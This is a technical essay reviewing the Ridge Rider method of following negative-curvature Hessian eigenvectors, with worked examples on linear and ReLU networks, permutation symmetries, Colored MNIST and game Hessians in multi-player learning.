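The table below gives their timings for two Qwen language models, along with the time per product that *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The last column is each time multiplied by 474, which is how long a single move would take with the settings of the digit experiment.

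| Model | Parameters | Batch and hardware | One product | One move along a ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 128 images, laptop-type CPU | about 5 s | 40 minutes |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 160 texts, 8 GPUs | 2.16 s | 17 minutes |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 64 texts, 8 GPUs | 9.36 s | 74 minutes |

A single ride of 1,000 moves on the 0.6-billion-parameter model would take about 12 days on those eight GPUs. The full tree of 1,884 rides would take 61 years, although separate machines could share the work. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore run one ride, but a systematic search would be practical only with far fewer products per move.

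Numerical precision also limits the method. Granziol and Juarev estimate typical errors of about 0.00001 per product in single precision but 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models. An error of 0.01 doesn't matter for a rough picture of the spectrum, but it could badly distort an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is within 0.01 of its nearest neighbour, for the same reason as sampling noise in reinforcement learning. They also found that a popular shortcut, treating the Hessian as a set of separate blocks along the diagonal, can give errors as large as the quantity it approximates and point in the wrong direction, so a copy that used it might not be on a ridge at all.

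Most work on large models also solves an easier problem than Ridge Rider does. It estimates how many eigenvalues lie in each range at fixed parameters, whereas Ridge Rider has to follow one particular eigenvector and correct it after every move. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that earlier measurements on models with up to 10 billion parameters used a Lanczos depth of only about 10 to 20, which gives poor resolution in the tails of the spectrum. They ran Lanczos much deeper on a language model with 150 million parameters and resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. A shallow run is likely to fail to separate the weaker negative eigenvalues that Ridge Rider needs for its higher ranks.

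Meterez and colleagues also tested whether a simple quadratic approximation of the loss can predict training. The approximation leaves out the part of the Hessian that produces negative curvature, because otherwise the approximate loss could fall without limit. Late in training, it predicted well how the loss changed for up to a tenth of the whole run. When started from checkpoints in the first 30% of training, it failed almost immediately at the two smaller batch sizes.

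The experiment doesn't establish that negative curvature stops mattering late in training. It tracked ordinary training, which may not move far along the directions of negative curvature that remain. Ridge Rider would follow exactly those directions, and predicting where the optimizer goes by itself gives little information about what Ridge Rider would find along them.

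## Small neural networks: what the branches at a symmetric saddle lead to

The digit experiments didn't show whether copies that learn in different orders end up as different classifiers. For a two-layer linear network, we can answer this by hand because the Hessian at zero weights has a simple formula. All the network's branches end in the same function. Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, but even a single ReLU unit can have branches that end in different functions.

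### Zero weights in a two-layer linear network

A linear network has no activation function, so it only multiplies and adds. With H hidden units, its output is

f(x) = Σ vᵢ(uᵢ · x), summed over the hidden units i

where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and vᵢ its outgoing weights. Let the loss be half the mean squared error. Multiplying out the square gives

L = ½ mean‖y‖² − Σ vᵢᵀCuᵢ + terms of degree four in the weights

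Here C is the input-output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the training data. Each entry is the average product of one output and one input.

There are no terms of degree one, so the gradient at zero weights is zero. No term of degree two links different units, so the Hessian there consists of H identical blocks, one per unit:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −C |
| −Cᵀ | 0 |

The singular value decomposition of C gives singular values sₖ and pairs of unit vectors, qₖ for the outputs and rₖ for the inputs, with Crₖ = sₖqₖ and Cᵀqₖ = sₖrₖ. Each pair is a mode, one pattern in the inputs that predicts one pattern in the outputs. The block multiplies (qₖ, rₖ) by −sₖ and (qₖ, −rₖ) by +sₖ. The nonzero eigenvalues are therefore ±sₖ, and each occurs once per hidden unit.

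Suppose the target is y = (3x₁, x₂), the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and there are two hidden units. The singular values are 3 and 1, so the eight eigenvalues at the origin are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each twice. A copy that follows a ridge with curvature −3 learns only the first output, and a copy that follows a ridge with curvature −1 learns only the second.

| What the network has learned | Loss | Negative curvatures |
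|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −3, −3, −1, −1 |
| Strong mode only | 0.5 | −1 |
| Weak mode only | 4.5 | −3, −2 |
| Both modes | 0 | none |

The two equal ridges for each mode differ only in how they split the mode between the hidden units, which doesn't affect the output. In the third row, the direction with curvature −3 adds the strong mode. The direction with curvature −2 turns the trained unit from the weak mode towards the strong one, which leads to the saddle in the second row. Every route through the table ends in the last row.

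This holds for two-layer linear networks in general, because every local minimum is a global one. With at least as many hidden units as modes, all the global minima give the same outputs for the training inputs. The branches therefore differ in the order in which the network learns the modes, but not in the outputs it ends up with for those inputs.

They agree even when the data allow more than one solution. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness and the network has to output that brightness. A network that uses only one of the pixels, either one, has zero loss. But C has a single mode, which weights the two pixels equally, and moving weight from one pixel to the other has zero curvature, so no ridge from the origin leads to a network that relies on only one pixel.

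The number of modes is also at most the number of outputs, so a linear network that predicts a single number has only one mode. A linear version of the digit classifier would have 128 equal curvatures per mode, so ranks 0 to 127 would all begin with the same mode. The real classifier already learned different digits first at ranks above 30, so its activation function probably made these curvatures unequal.

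### Deeper networks and ReLU units

The formula depends on having exactly two layers. In a linear network with three layers, every term of the output is a product of three weights, so the loss has no terms of degree two in the weights and the Hessian at the origin is zero. The three-weight chain in the first section is the smallest example. The Hessian at the origin is also zero with smooth activation functions that output zero at zero, provided there are no biases.

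Starting slightly away from the origin restores a little curvature. In a three-layer network with weights of about 0.01, the curvatures are roughly a hundred times smaller than in the two-layer case. They also depend on the random weights, so separate runs would not find the same ridges.

Rawal and DeWeese found that a deep nonlinear network with one output has few distinct ways to leave the origin. Even if the target contains several features, the network first learns a single signal that combines them. The data and the target determine how much each feature contributes, so there isn't a separate direction to branch along for each feature.

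ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, causes a different problem because it can leave the Hessian undefined at zero weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with output v · max(0, ux) and two training examples, with inputs 1 and −2 and a target of 1 for both. Near zero weights, the loss changes by about −½uv if u is positive and +uv if u is negative. The second derivative that links u and v is therefore −0.5 for positive u and 1 for negative u, so it has no single value at zero.

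There are still two ways downhill. Increasing u and v together fits the first example, and decreasing u while increasing v fits the second. Reversing either move leads uphill, so the downhill directions don't come in opposite pairs as they do at an ordinary saddle. Each downhill direction leads to a local minimum with a loss of 0.25, where the network outputs 1 for the example it fits and 0 for the other. The two minima give different functions, and the network has only one hidden unit, so relabelling units can't turn one into the other.

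This small network shows that branches can lead to different behaviour, but not that Ridge Rider is needed to find them. If v starts small and positive, gradient descent reaches one minimum or the other depending on the sign of u, so a few random restarts would find both.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies "escape directions", which play a role similar to Hessian eigenvectors at an ordinary saddle. In the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. Deeper layers are therefore biased towards a single mode, although the guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16. A version of Ridge Rider for deep ReLU networks could branch along escape directions, but it would need the slower ones as well as the optimal one.

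ReLU can also make software compute the wrong curvature away from the origin. Arjevani gives the example of averaging max(0, x − w) over inputs x from a standard normal distribution. At w = 0 the average has a curvature of about 0.40. Automatic differentiation, the usual way to compute derivatives of a network, returns zero for almost every x because each function is made of straight pieces, so averaging over more samples still gives zero. Subtracting gradients at two nearby points, as some software for large models does, can detect the missing curvature if the points are far enough apart that the kink lies between them for some samples.

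### What happens when two hidden units are copies

Wide networks have many other symmetric saddles. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) proves that every zero-gradient point in a network with H − 1 hidden units gives lines of zero-gradient points in a network with H units.

Splitting one unit into two produces one of these lines. If the original unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weights v, both new units have incoming weights u, and their outgoing weights are λv and (1 − λ)v, where λ can be any number. The output stays the same. The slopes along each new unit's outgoing weights equal the old slopes, and the slopes along the incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the old ones. The old slopes are all zero, so the new ones are too.

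Now move the two sets of incoming weights apart, by (1 − λ)d for one unit and −λd for the other. To first order, the effects on the output cancel. The loss changes by approximately

½λ(1 − λ) · dᵀBd

where B is the average over the training data of (e · v)σ″(u · x)xxᵀ. Here e is the network's output minus the target, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function.

Whether this gives a ridge depends on B:

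- If B has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the loss falls in some splitting direction for every λ except 0 and 1.
- If B has only negative eigenvalues, the ridges occur where λ is between 0 and 1.
- If B has only positive eigenvalues, there is no such ridge between 0 and 1, and copying a unit at a minimum can produce another minimum.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves that copying a unit at a saddle produces only saddles.

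With equal copies, where λ = ½, the two signs of d lead to the same network. Take two units that square their input and have fixed outgoing weights of ½:

f(x) = ½(u₁ · x)² + ½(u₂ · x)²

The target is 3x₁² + x₂², and the loss is half the sum of squared errors in the coefficients. With both units at (1.73, 0), the network computes 3x₁² and has a loss of 0.5. Moving the units' second weights apart to d and −d adds d²x₂² to the output and changes the loss to ½(1 − d²)². A copy that follows this ridge therefore reaches zero loss at d = 1, with units (1.73, 1) and (1.73, −1). Following the eigenvector in the opposite direction swaps the two units, so Ridge Rider would find the same solution twice.

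This can happen in very many places. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs paths between relabelled minima along which two units become identical and exchange roles. The points where the units are identical have zero gradient, and some of them are saddles, including some in a network trained on MNIST. The paper's lower bound implies that a hidden layer of 128 units has at least 63 times as many such points as it has relabelled copies of one minimum. A search that branched at many of these points could fill its archive with swapped copies.

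### Learning as movement from saddle to saddle

Networks with small initial weights often learn in stages, with sudden drops in the loss separated by long plateaus. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain the plateaus as periods when the network is near a saddle that corresponds to a narrower network. Two units with identical weights stay identical, like the parameters on the line of symmetry in the first section, so they act as one. A network near such a point therefore behaves as though it had fewer units. After leaving the saddle, it can act like a network with one more unit until it reaches the next saddle.

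Each stage therefore adds another mode in a linear network, another kink in the function in a ReLU network, or another attention head (the unit that combines information from different positions in the input) in a simplified attention layer. Not all of these saddles come from exact copies of a unit. In the networks Zhang and colleagues studied, training visited saddles with silent units, proportional weights or, in the linear case, units that are combinations of others. Silent units are interchangeable, so activating a different one next gives the same network with its units relabelled.

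In linear networks, the data determine which mode gradient descent learns first, because the mode with the largest singular value has the steepest downhill curvature. Gradient descent then repeats the process with the remaining modes.

In networks where each unit's contribution is quadratic in its incoming weights, such as linear attention, the random starting values determine which unit grows first. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight that grows at a rate equal to its own square. If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The output is cubic in the weights when the outgoing weight is included, so the Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero, and Ridge Rider has no negative-curvature direction to follow. This matters little if the heads are interchangeable, because the solutions would differ mostly in which head gets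 which role.

Ridge Rider could visit saddles that gradient descent skips. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses a form of linear attention that has d modes and one set of zero-gradient points for each subset of those modes, giving 2ᵈ sets. Gradient descent learns the modes in order of decreasing eigenvalue, so it passes near only d + 1 of these sets, or 11 of 1,024 when d = 10.

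But more intermediate stops don't necessarily lead to more final solutions. In the two-layer linear network, ten modes can be learned in 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same function. The order only affects the result if training stops early. Stopping the earlier example after one mode gives two networks that compute different functions, but the unusual one has a loss of 4.5, compared with 0.5 for the other.

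This account of learning doesn't always apply. A tanh network, which uses a smooth S-shaped activation function, initially grows along one mode like a linear network. But it doesn't generally continue to the saddle of a one-unit network, because proportional tanh units can't be merged into one. The account also doesn't apply to networks with large random initial weights, which start too far from the symmetric sets. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes it as an open problem to prove that the weights move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

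### How much of the difference between trained networks is relabelling?

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have very different parameters. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that much of this difference comes from how the hidden units are ordered, and that the units can be reordered so that both networks lie in the same low-loss region. To test this, researchers match the units of one network to those of the other and measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks. A rise in loss between the endpoints is called a barrier.

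The network of squared inputs shows why matching units matters. Averaging the solution (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) with its swapped copy puts both units at (1.73, 0), the saddle with a loss of 0.5. Swapping the units back makes the two networks identical, so the barrier disappears.

Matching also works on some real networks. Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) is among the best-known matching methods. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) summarises earlier results in which matching nearly removed the barrier between ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 images. Matching works better for wider networks and worse for deeper ones.

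This suggests that relabelling accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between ordinary training runs. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that the activations of an averaged network can still vary too little after alignment, a problem known as variance collapse. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists orthogonal changes of coordinates as another symmetry to account for, alongside permutations, and describes recent extensions of this work to transformers.

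Two networks can also differ without a barrier between them. In the example with two identical pixels, a network that uses only the first pixel, one that uses only the second, and every weighted average of the two give the right answer on all the training data. The barrier is therefore zero, but the two networks disagree when the pixels differ. Low loss along the line doesn't rule out the kind of difference that Ridge Rider is supposed to find.

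*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version of this problem. Some architectures are designed to break the symmetry between hidden units, for example by fixing or removing different weights in each unit, but the units may still be interchangeable on the data. A unit that cannot read one pixel can often reconstruct it from correlated pixels, so training can assign the same feature to different units in different runs.

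Which unit learns which feature depends on how large the weights have to be. If the second pixel is always a tenth as bright as the first, a unit that can't read the first pixel needs a weight of 10 on the second to do what another unit does with a weight of 1 on the first. Training tends to favour smaller weights, so the first feature will usually go to the unit that can read it directly. If the penalty for switching is weaker, the assignment may vary between runs. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that symmetry breaking is a matter of degree, and that transformations which barely change the outputs on familiar inputs can change them substantially on other inputs.

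Alignment studies also mostly compare ordinary training runs, which may all tend toward the same easily learned solutions, so these studies are weak evidence about solutions that gradient descent rarely reaches.

### Flat directions

Some symmetries are continuous, unlike permutations, which jump from one point to another. In a chain of two weights with loss ½(uv − 1)², multiplying u by any positive factor and dividing v by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The solutions therefore form a curve along which the loss is flat. At (1, 1) the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue's direction, (1, −1), is tangent to this curve.

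Kühn and Rosenow (2026) show more generally, in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, that if a continuous symmetry moves a point of zero gradient, the direction it moves in is a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Permutations don't produce such zeros, although they can force eigenvalues to repeat, as in the lever game. The origin of the two-weight chain has no flat direction either, because rescaling zero weights doesn't move them.

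Rides often end at points where the gradient isn't zero, and there a flat direction can gain negative curvature and become a false ridge. At (1.1, 1.1), just past the solution, the curvature along (1, −1) is −0.21. A copy that follows this direction reaches about (1.56, 0.64), where uv is again 1, so it computes the same function with different weights.

ReLU networks have fewer exact continuous symmetries than linear ones, but many of the linear symmetries still hold approximately. Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. The linear version has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 nonzero ones. They then gradually changed the activation function from linear (ε = 0) to ReLU (ε = 1). Most of the zero eigenvalues grew in proportion to ε² and remained small, while 20 stayed at exactly zero because ReLU units still allow rescaling.

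A similar pattern appeared in a network with 410,880 parameters trained on CIFAR-10. With rescaled inputs, the theory predicted only 900 directions of high curvature, and the 5,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues covered about 95% of that 900-dimensional space. The remaining eigenvectors must therefore lie almost entirely along approximate symmetries and input directions with little variation. The uncovered 5% is equivalent to about 45 exceptions, which could include some useful ridges. But moving along one of the remaining eigenvectors with a weak negative eigenvalue would probably change the function very little.

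This network was at the end of training and reached only 53% test accuracy, so results from it may not apply well to an early saddle. Even so, ranking eigenvectors by curvature alone is risky when most of the small eigenvalues come from near-symmetries. A simple check is to take a short step along the ridge and measure how much the outputs change, including on unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing one ridge from a cluster

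Symmetry can also make eigenvalues almost equal. Arjevani analyses an 18-parameter, three-layer ReLU network that separates two clusters of points. Without biases in the final layer, the minima he studies have six nonzero eigenvalues in three equal pairs. Adding the biases splits two of the pairs. With more classes (k in total) and random class centres, a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 distinct ones.

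Arjevani finds that exact weight symmetries generally account for a vanishing fraction of the zero eigenvalues, and traces the patterns to symmetries of the network's derivatives combined with those of the data. Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the small eigenvalues to weight symmetries, but they include symmetries that are exact in a linear network and only approximate with ReLU. This difference in what they count explains much of the apparent disagreement.

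Either way, clustered eigenvalues are a problem for Ridge Rider because the gaps between them are small. Both papers mainly examine trained networks, but the same symmetries could create clusters at the saddles where branching begins.

If a continuous symmetry connects the directions in a cluster, one ride is enough. In the linear network with singular values of 3 and 1, that means following one ridge for each mode instead of two. In a nonlinear network, however, following one ridge per cluster can miss solutions. Four identical hidden units can separate into one and three, or into two pairs. Both splits have the same curvature, but relabelling the units can't turn one into the other, so they may lead to different networks. The split into pairs takes one ride, because reversing the direction only relabels the units. The split into one and three takes two, because it can matter whether the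 single unit's weights increase or decrease. Trying both splits therefore takes three rides, whereas following three arbitrary eigenvectors in both directions takes six and may miss both splits.

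## Coloured digits: looking for a rule that survives a change of data

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested Ridge Rider on Colored MNIST, a version of the digit data in which colour predicts the label well during training but is misleading at test time. They had to change Ridge Rider considerably for this task, and the changed method no longer branches.

### Two clues, one of them unreliable

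*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST as a two-class problem. Each image gets its label and colour in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. Each label flips with probability 0.25.
3. The image is red if the resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that a fixed share of images get the wrong colour. That share is 20% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

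The two simplest rules then have these accuracies:

| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Go by digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Parker-Holder and colleagues list 75% as the optimal score. Because the flips are random, no rule that ignores colour can beat it on new images. But 75% is optimal only for a rule that has to work however colour is related to the label. A rule based on colour does better in training, and anyone who knew that the relationship reverses in the test could score 90% there by reversing that rule.

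### Why ordinary training learns the colour

*Invariant Risk Minimization* explains that an algorithm that only minimises training error will tend to use the colour, because the label correlates more strongly with the colour than with the digit. Combining the two doesn't improve accuracy. In the pooled training data, they point to different labels for 32.5% of the images, and the colour is right in 65% of those cases. The ideal classifier for this data therefore always predicts the label from the colour, with 85% accuracy, and uses the digit only to adjust its confidence. Ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training images, presumably because the network also memorised some of their labels.

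This makes Colored MNIST an odd test for Ridge Rider, because the solutions don't have equally low training loss. The ordinary training loss, average cross-entropy, is at best 0.56 using the digit alone, 0.42 using the colour alone and 0.35 using both. Adding a little colour information to a digit-only classifier lowers its loss, so that classifier isn't a minimum, and a search for minima of the ordinary loss would not end there, however many ridges it followed.

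### A direction that both training sets share

Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the task as a coordination game. Two players agree on a training method and a starting network. Each then receives one of the training sets and, without communicating, has to learn the same features as the other. Anything they can both rely on should look the same in both sets, so the researchers look for a direction e that satisfies

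H₁e = λe and H₂e = λe, with λ < 0

where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the loss on the two sets.

Such a direction usually doesn't exist for raw images. The two-layer linear network from the previous section shows why, since its curvatures at zero weights depend only on the correlations between inputs and outputs. If the colour, digit class and label are each coded as −1 or 1, the digit class has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both sets, while the colour has a correlation of 0.6 in the first set and 0.8 in the second. With one hidden unit, each set gives one ridge, and the two ridges differ in both direction and curvature. The first weights colour and digit in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5 and has a curvature of −0.78, while the second weights them in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5 and has a curvature of −0.94.

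The remedy is to use the early layers as a feature extractor and apply Ridge Rider only to the parameters of the later layers. If the extractor passes on only the digit class, both datasets have the same ridge, with a curvature of −0.5. If it passes on only the colour, the ridge has the same direction in both datasets but its curvature is −0.6 in one and −0.8 in the other, which is why the eigenvalues have to match too.

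Two added losses train the extractor to produce such a ridge. The first also adjusts e, and has four terms:

- One rewards a high correlation between He and e in each training set, which makes e close to an eigenvector of both Hessians.
- One is meant to make the curvature along e negative.
- One is the ordinary training loss on both sets, which stops the extractor from discarding everything useful.
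- One penalises any difference between the two curvatures along e.

The second loss applies only to the extractor and compares the Hessians along random directions. One term measures whether a random direction is about equally close to being an eigenvector in both sets. The other penalises the difference in curvature relative to the size of the curvatures, so the extractor can't reduce it just by shrinking both Hessians.

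The first two terms of the first loss have the wrong sign in the paper. With positive weights, minimising them favours positive curvature, although the text describes the resulting curvature as negative. The code or the weights presumably differed from the printed formula.

Even with the signs corrected, the training loss and the curvature term both reward using colour, because colour has the stronger correlation with the label, while the term that penalises the difference works against it. In the linear example, suppose the extractor outputs a weighted sum of colour and digit class, with a weight vector of fixed length. Without the training loss, it drops the colour only if the coefficient of the curvature term is less than a seventh of the coefficient of the term that penalises the difference. Whether the method finds the digit therefore depends on how the user sets these coefficients.

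The procedure starts from small random weights and first trains the extractor and e on these losses, restarting with a new network if the loss stays high. It then steps along e in the later layers, updates the extractor and e by gradient descent, and repeats. Parker-Holder and colleagues call the end of the first stage the maximally invariant saddle, but neither loss makes the gradient small or tests for a symmetry.

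### What 58.4% shows

The table gives the accuracies with 95% confidence intervals. Invariant risk minimization, introduced in the same paper as the data, adds a penalty on gradients to the training loss so that one final classifier has to suit both training sets.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge Rider with a shared eigenvector | 65.5% ± 1.7 | 58.4% ± 2.4 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% ± 1.7 | 17.8% ± 1.3 |
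| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% ± 0.7 | 65.7% ± 1.4 |
| Best rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Ridge Rider clearly didn't rely much on colour. Its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points between training and test, whereas a pure colour rule would lose 75. But it didn't learn the digits well. Its training and test accuracies match those of a classifier that goes by colour on about 9% of images, goes by digit on 49%, and guesses on the other 42%. For invariant risk minimization, the same calculation gives 5%, 71% and 23%. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe their result as "in line with" methods that find the digit, which is generous because the two confidence intervals for test accuracy don't overlap.

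The 58.4% is also a peak accuracy, averaged over 30 runs and reached after nine steps along the ridge. If the researchers chose the ninth step by looking at test accuracy, the figure is somewhat optimistic, because a user with new data wouldn't know when to stop.

Invariant risk minimization isn't a very reliable benchmark either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that its practical version can miss the reliable feature and do worse than ordinary training. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiments, the failure was clearest when colour was the reliable feature instead of the digit. Testing Ridge Rider with the same swap would show whether it finds whichever feature is stable, or whether its settings happen to suit digits.

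It's also unclear how much following the ridge contributed. The extractor trains by gradient descent throughout, and its losses remove the colour. The obvious control is to keep the extractor and its losses but train the later layers by gradient descent too. Parker-Holder and colleagues don't report one, so nine steps along an eigenvector may have been no better than nine steps of gradient descent.

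### The method needs to know where the data came from

The shared-eigenvector method works only if someone has divided the training data by source. If the same 50,000 images were shuffled before being split in two, colour would correlate with the label at about 0.7 in both halves. Colour would then pass the same tests as the digit class and have the steeper ridge.

The sources also have to differ enough. With only 100 images from each training set, the typical sampling error in the difference between the two colour correlations is 0.1, half the true difference of 0.2. Small batches could therefore hide much of the evidence against colour. In experiments on synthetic data, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that increasing the diversity of the environments improved feature selection more than any other change. More samples helped too, but with diminishing returns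 once diversity was high.

Unlike the lever game, this experiment has no symmetry to break. Exchanging colour and digit changes the loss, because one is a better predictor than the other, so the two clues don't produce repeated eigenvalues. The two players aren't really separate either, since both Hessians enter the same loss. The procedure also follows one agreed direction and returns a single classifier, rather than several to choose from.

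Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a use closer to the original method: find a short list of different solutions using only the training data, then pick one with validation data. Because the list is short, this leaves little room for overfitting to the validation data, and standard bounds for finite sets of hypotheses quantify the risk. They didn't try this on Colored MNIST. It would fail in the linear example, because the pooled data give a single ridge that mixes colour and digit in the ratio 0.7 to 0.5.

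### Training classifiers to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) produced such a list without using curvature. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, but the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the target setting have to be close to statistically independent. The user then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that does best on them. Each training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

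Requiring two heads to be independent is in one respect better than requiring them to disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the other on the unlabelled images may still be using the same feature.

One test of DivDis used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background, water or land, always matched the bird during training. DivDis classified 82.4% of the worst-scoring group correctly, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Adding the same selection step to independently trained networks raised their score only to 36.0%. This comparison is good evidence that the gain came from making the heads differ, and the Ridge Rider experiment lacks a control of this kind.

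*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BAT, which trains separate networks in sequence. It trains the first normally, then trains the second to fit the same labels while making different predictions from the first on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution.

A theorem in the paper shows why this can lead to a different feature. Suppose colour and shape are each 0 or 1 and always match in training, and the first network classifies by colour. If colour and shape never match in the unlabelled images, the second network must output 0 when the colour is 1 and the shape is 0, and 1 in the opposite case. Since it must also classify the matched training images correctly, the only rule it can use is to classify by shape.

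D-BAT raised test accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on a dataset also called Colored MNIST, but that figure isn't comparable with Ridge Rider's 58.4%. D-BAT's version has ten classes, and in training each digit has its own colour, so either colour or shape alone predicts the label perfectly. Pagliardini and colleagues also used labelled images with random colours to choose the better of their two networks. When the unlabelled images showed only digits absent from training, the accuracy was still 90.1%.

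The two-class version would be harder for both methods. Its training data already contain every combination of colour and digit class, and when the two disagree, the label usually matches the colour. A classifier that uses the digit therefore reaches only 75% training accuracy, compared with 85% for one that uses colour. Lee, Yao and Finn acknowledge that their heads won't diversify when only one function can reach a low training loss.

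When several functions fit the data, DivDis and D-BAT have a clear advantage over branching along ridges, because they compare the classifiers' predictions and not just their weights. Pagliardini and colleagues make this point against an earlier method that keeps two classifiers' weights perpendicular, and it applies to perpendicular ridges too. DivDis and D-BAT don't need training data divided by source, but they do need unlabelled images in which the clues point to different labels, and some labelled ones to choose between the resulting classifiers.

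Results also depend heavily on which unlabelled images the user has. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis and D-BAT and found that neither is best in all cases. Their definitions suggest why. If colour and digit point to different labels on half the unlabelled images, a colour rule and a digit rule are independent, as DivDis requires, but they agree too often for D-BAT. If colour and digit always conflict, the two rules disagree completely, which suits D-BAT but not DivDis. In the test set used for Ridge Rider, they conflict on 70% of the images, which is ideal for neither method. The comparison doesn't cover methods published since 2023.

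## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: branching when each player has its own loss

Every problem so far has had a single loss, including the lever game, where both players receive the same payoff. But often each learner has its own loss. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Lorraine and colleagues extended Ridge Rider to such problems and called the extension Generalized Ridge Rider. Their main test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect.

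### Two losses can make the parameters rotate

In simultaneous gradient descent, players A and B each move their own parameters down their own loss. Putting the two gradients end to end gives the joint gradient. Its matrix of derivatives takes the place of the Hessian, and Lorraine and colleagues call it the game Hessian:

| | |
|---|---|
| ∂²L_A/∂A² | ∂²L_A/∂A∂B |
| ∂²L_B/∂B∂A | ∂²L_B/∂B² |

An ordinary Hessian is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. The two off-diagonal blocks of the game Hessian come from different losses and need not match, so its eigenvalues can be complex.

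This already happens in matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. Let x and y measure how far A and B lean towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). A's average loss is −xy and B's is xy, so the joint gradient is (−y, x) and the game Hessian is

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are i and −i, and it has no real eigenvector, so there is no ridge to follow. If B leans towards heads, A moves towards heads to match, B then moves towards tails to avoid matching, and A follows. The players circle the solution at (0, 0), where both choose at random. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from it by about 1.005, so after 100 steps they are 64% further away than when they started.

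LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) avoids this by having each player account for how its own parameters will affect the other's next gradient step. In matching pennies, it adds ηx to A's gradient and ηy to B's, where η is the step size each player assumes for the other. The eigenvalues become η ± i. With η = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.906, so the players converge to it.

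### A boundary without a saddle

With one loss, a run that starts exactly on the boundary between two solutions moves downhill along that boundary. If it converges, it reaches a point of zero gradient, normally a saddle, so it makes sense to search for points where the gradient is small. With two losses, a run on the boundary can instead circle forever.

The following game adds the matching-pennies losses to a loss that both players share, with r² = x² + y²:

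L_A = ½r² − ¼r⁴ − xy and L_B = ½r² − ¼r⁴ + xy

With very small steps, every run that starts inside the circle r = 1 spirals in to the centre and every run that starts outside it spirals away, so two starts on opposite sides of the circle end up in different places, however close together they are. But the joint gradient has length 1 everywhere on the circle. It is zero only at the centre, where the eigenvalues are 1 ± i and no direction leads away. The gradient's length grows steadily with r, so a search for a small gradient ends at the centre from any start, and Ridge Rider would have no direction to branch along. If we remove the xy terms, both players have the same loss and the gradient is zero all the way around the circle.

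This boundary is related to a Hopf bifurcation. In the study of dynamical systems, a bifurcation is usually a change in a system's behaviour as one of its settings varies. In a Hopf bifurcation, a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis and a circling path appears or disappears. For example, if the term ½r² above becomes ½μr², the eigenvalues at the centre are μ ± i and the boundary has radius √μ. As μ falls to zero, the circle shrinks onto the centre, and below zero the centre no longer attracts any runs. Lorraine and colleagues use "bifurcation" more loosely, for a place where a small change in the players' starting parameters leads to a different outcome.

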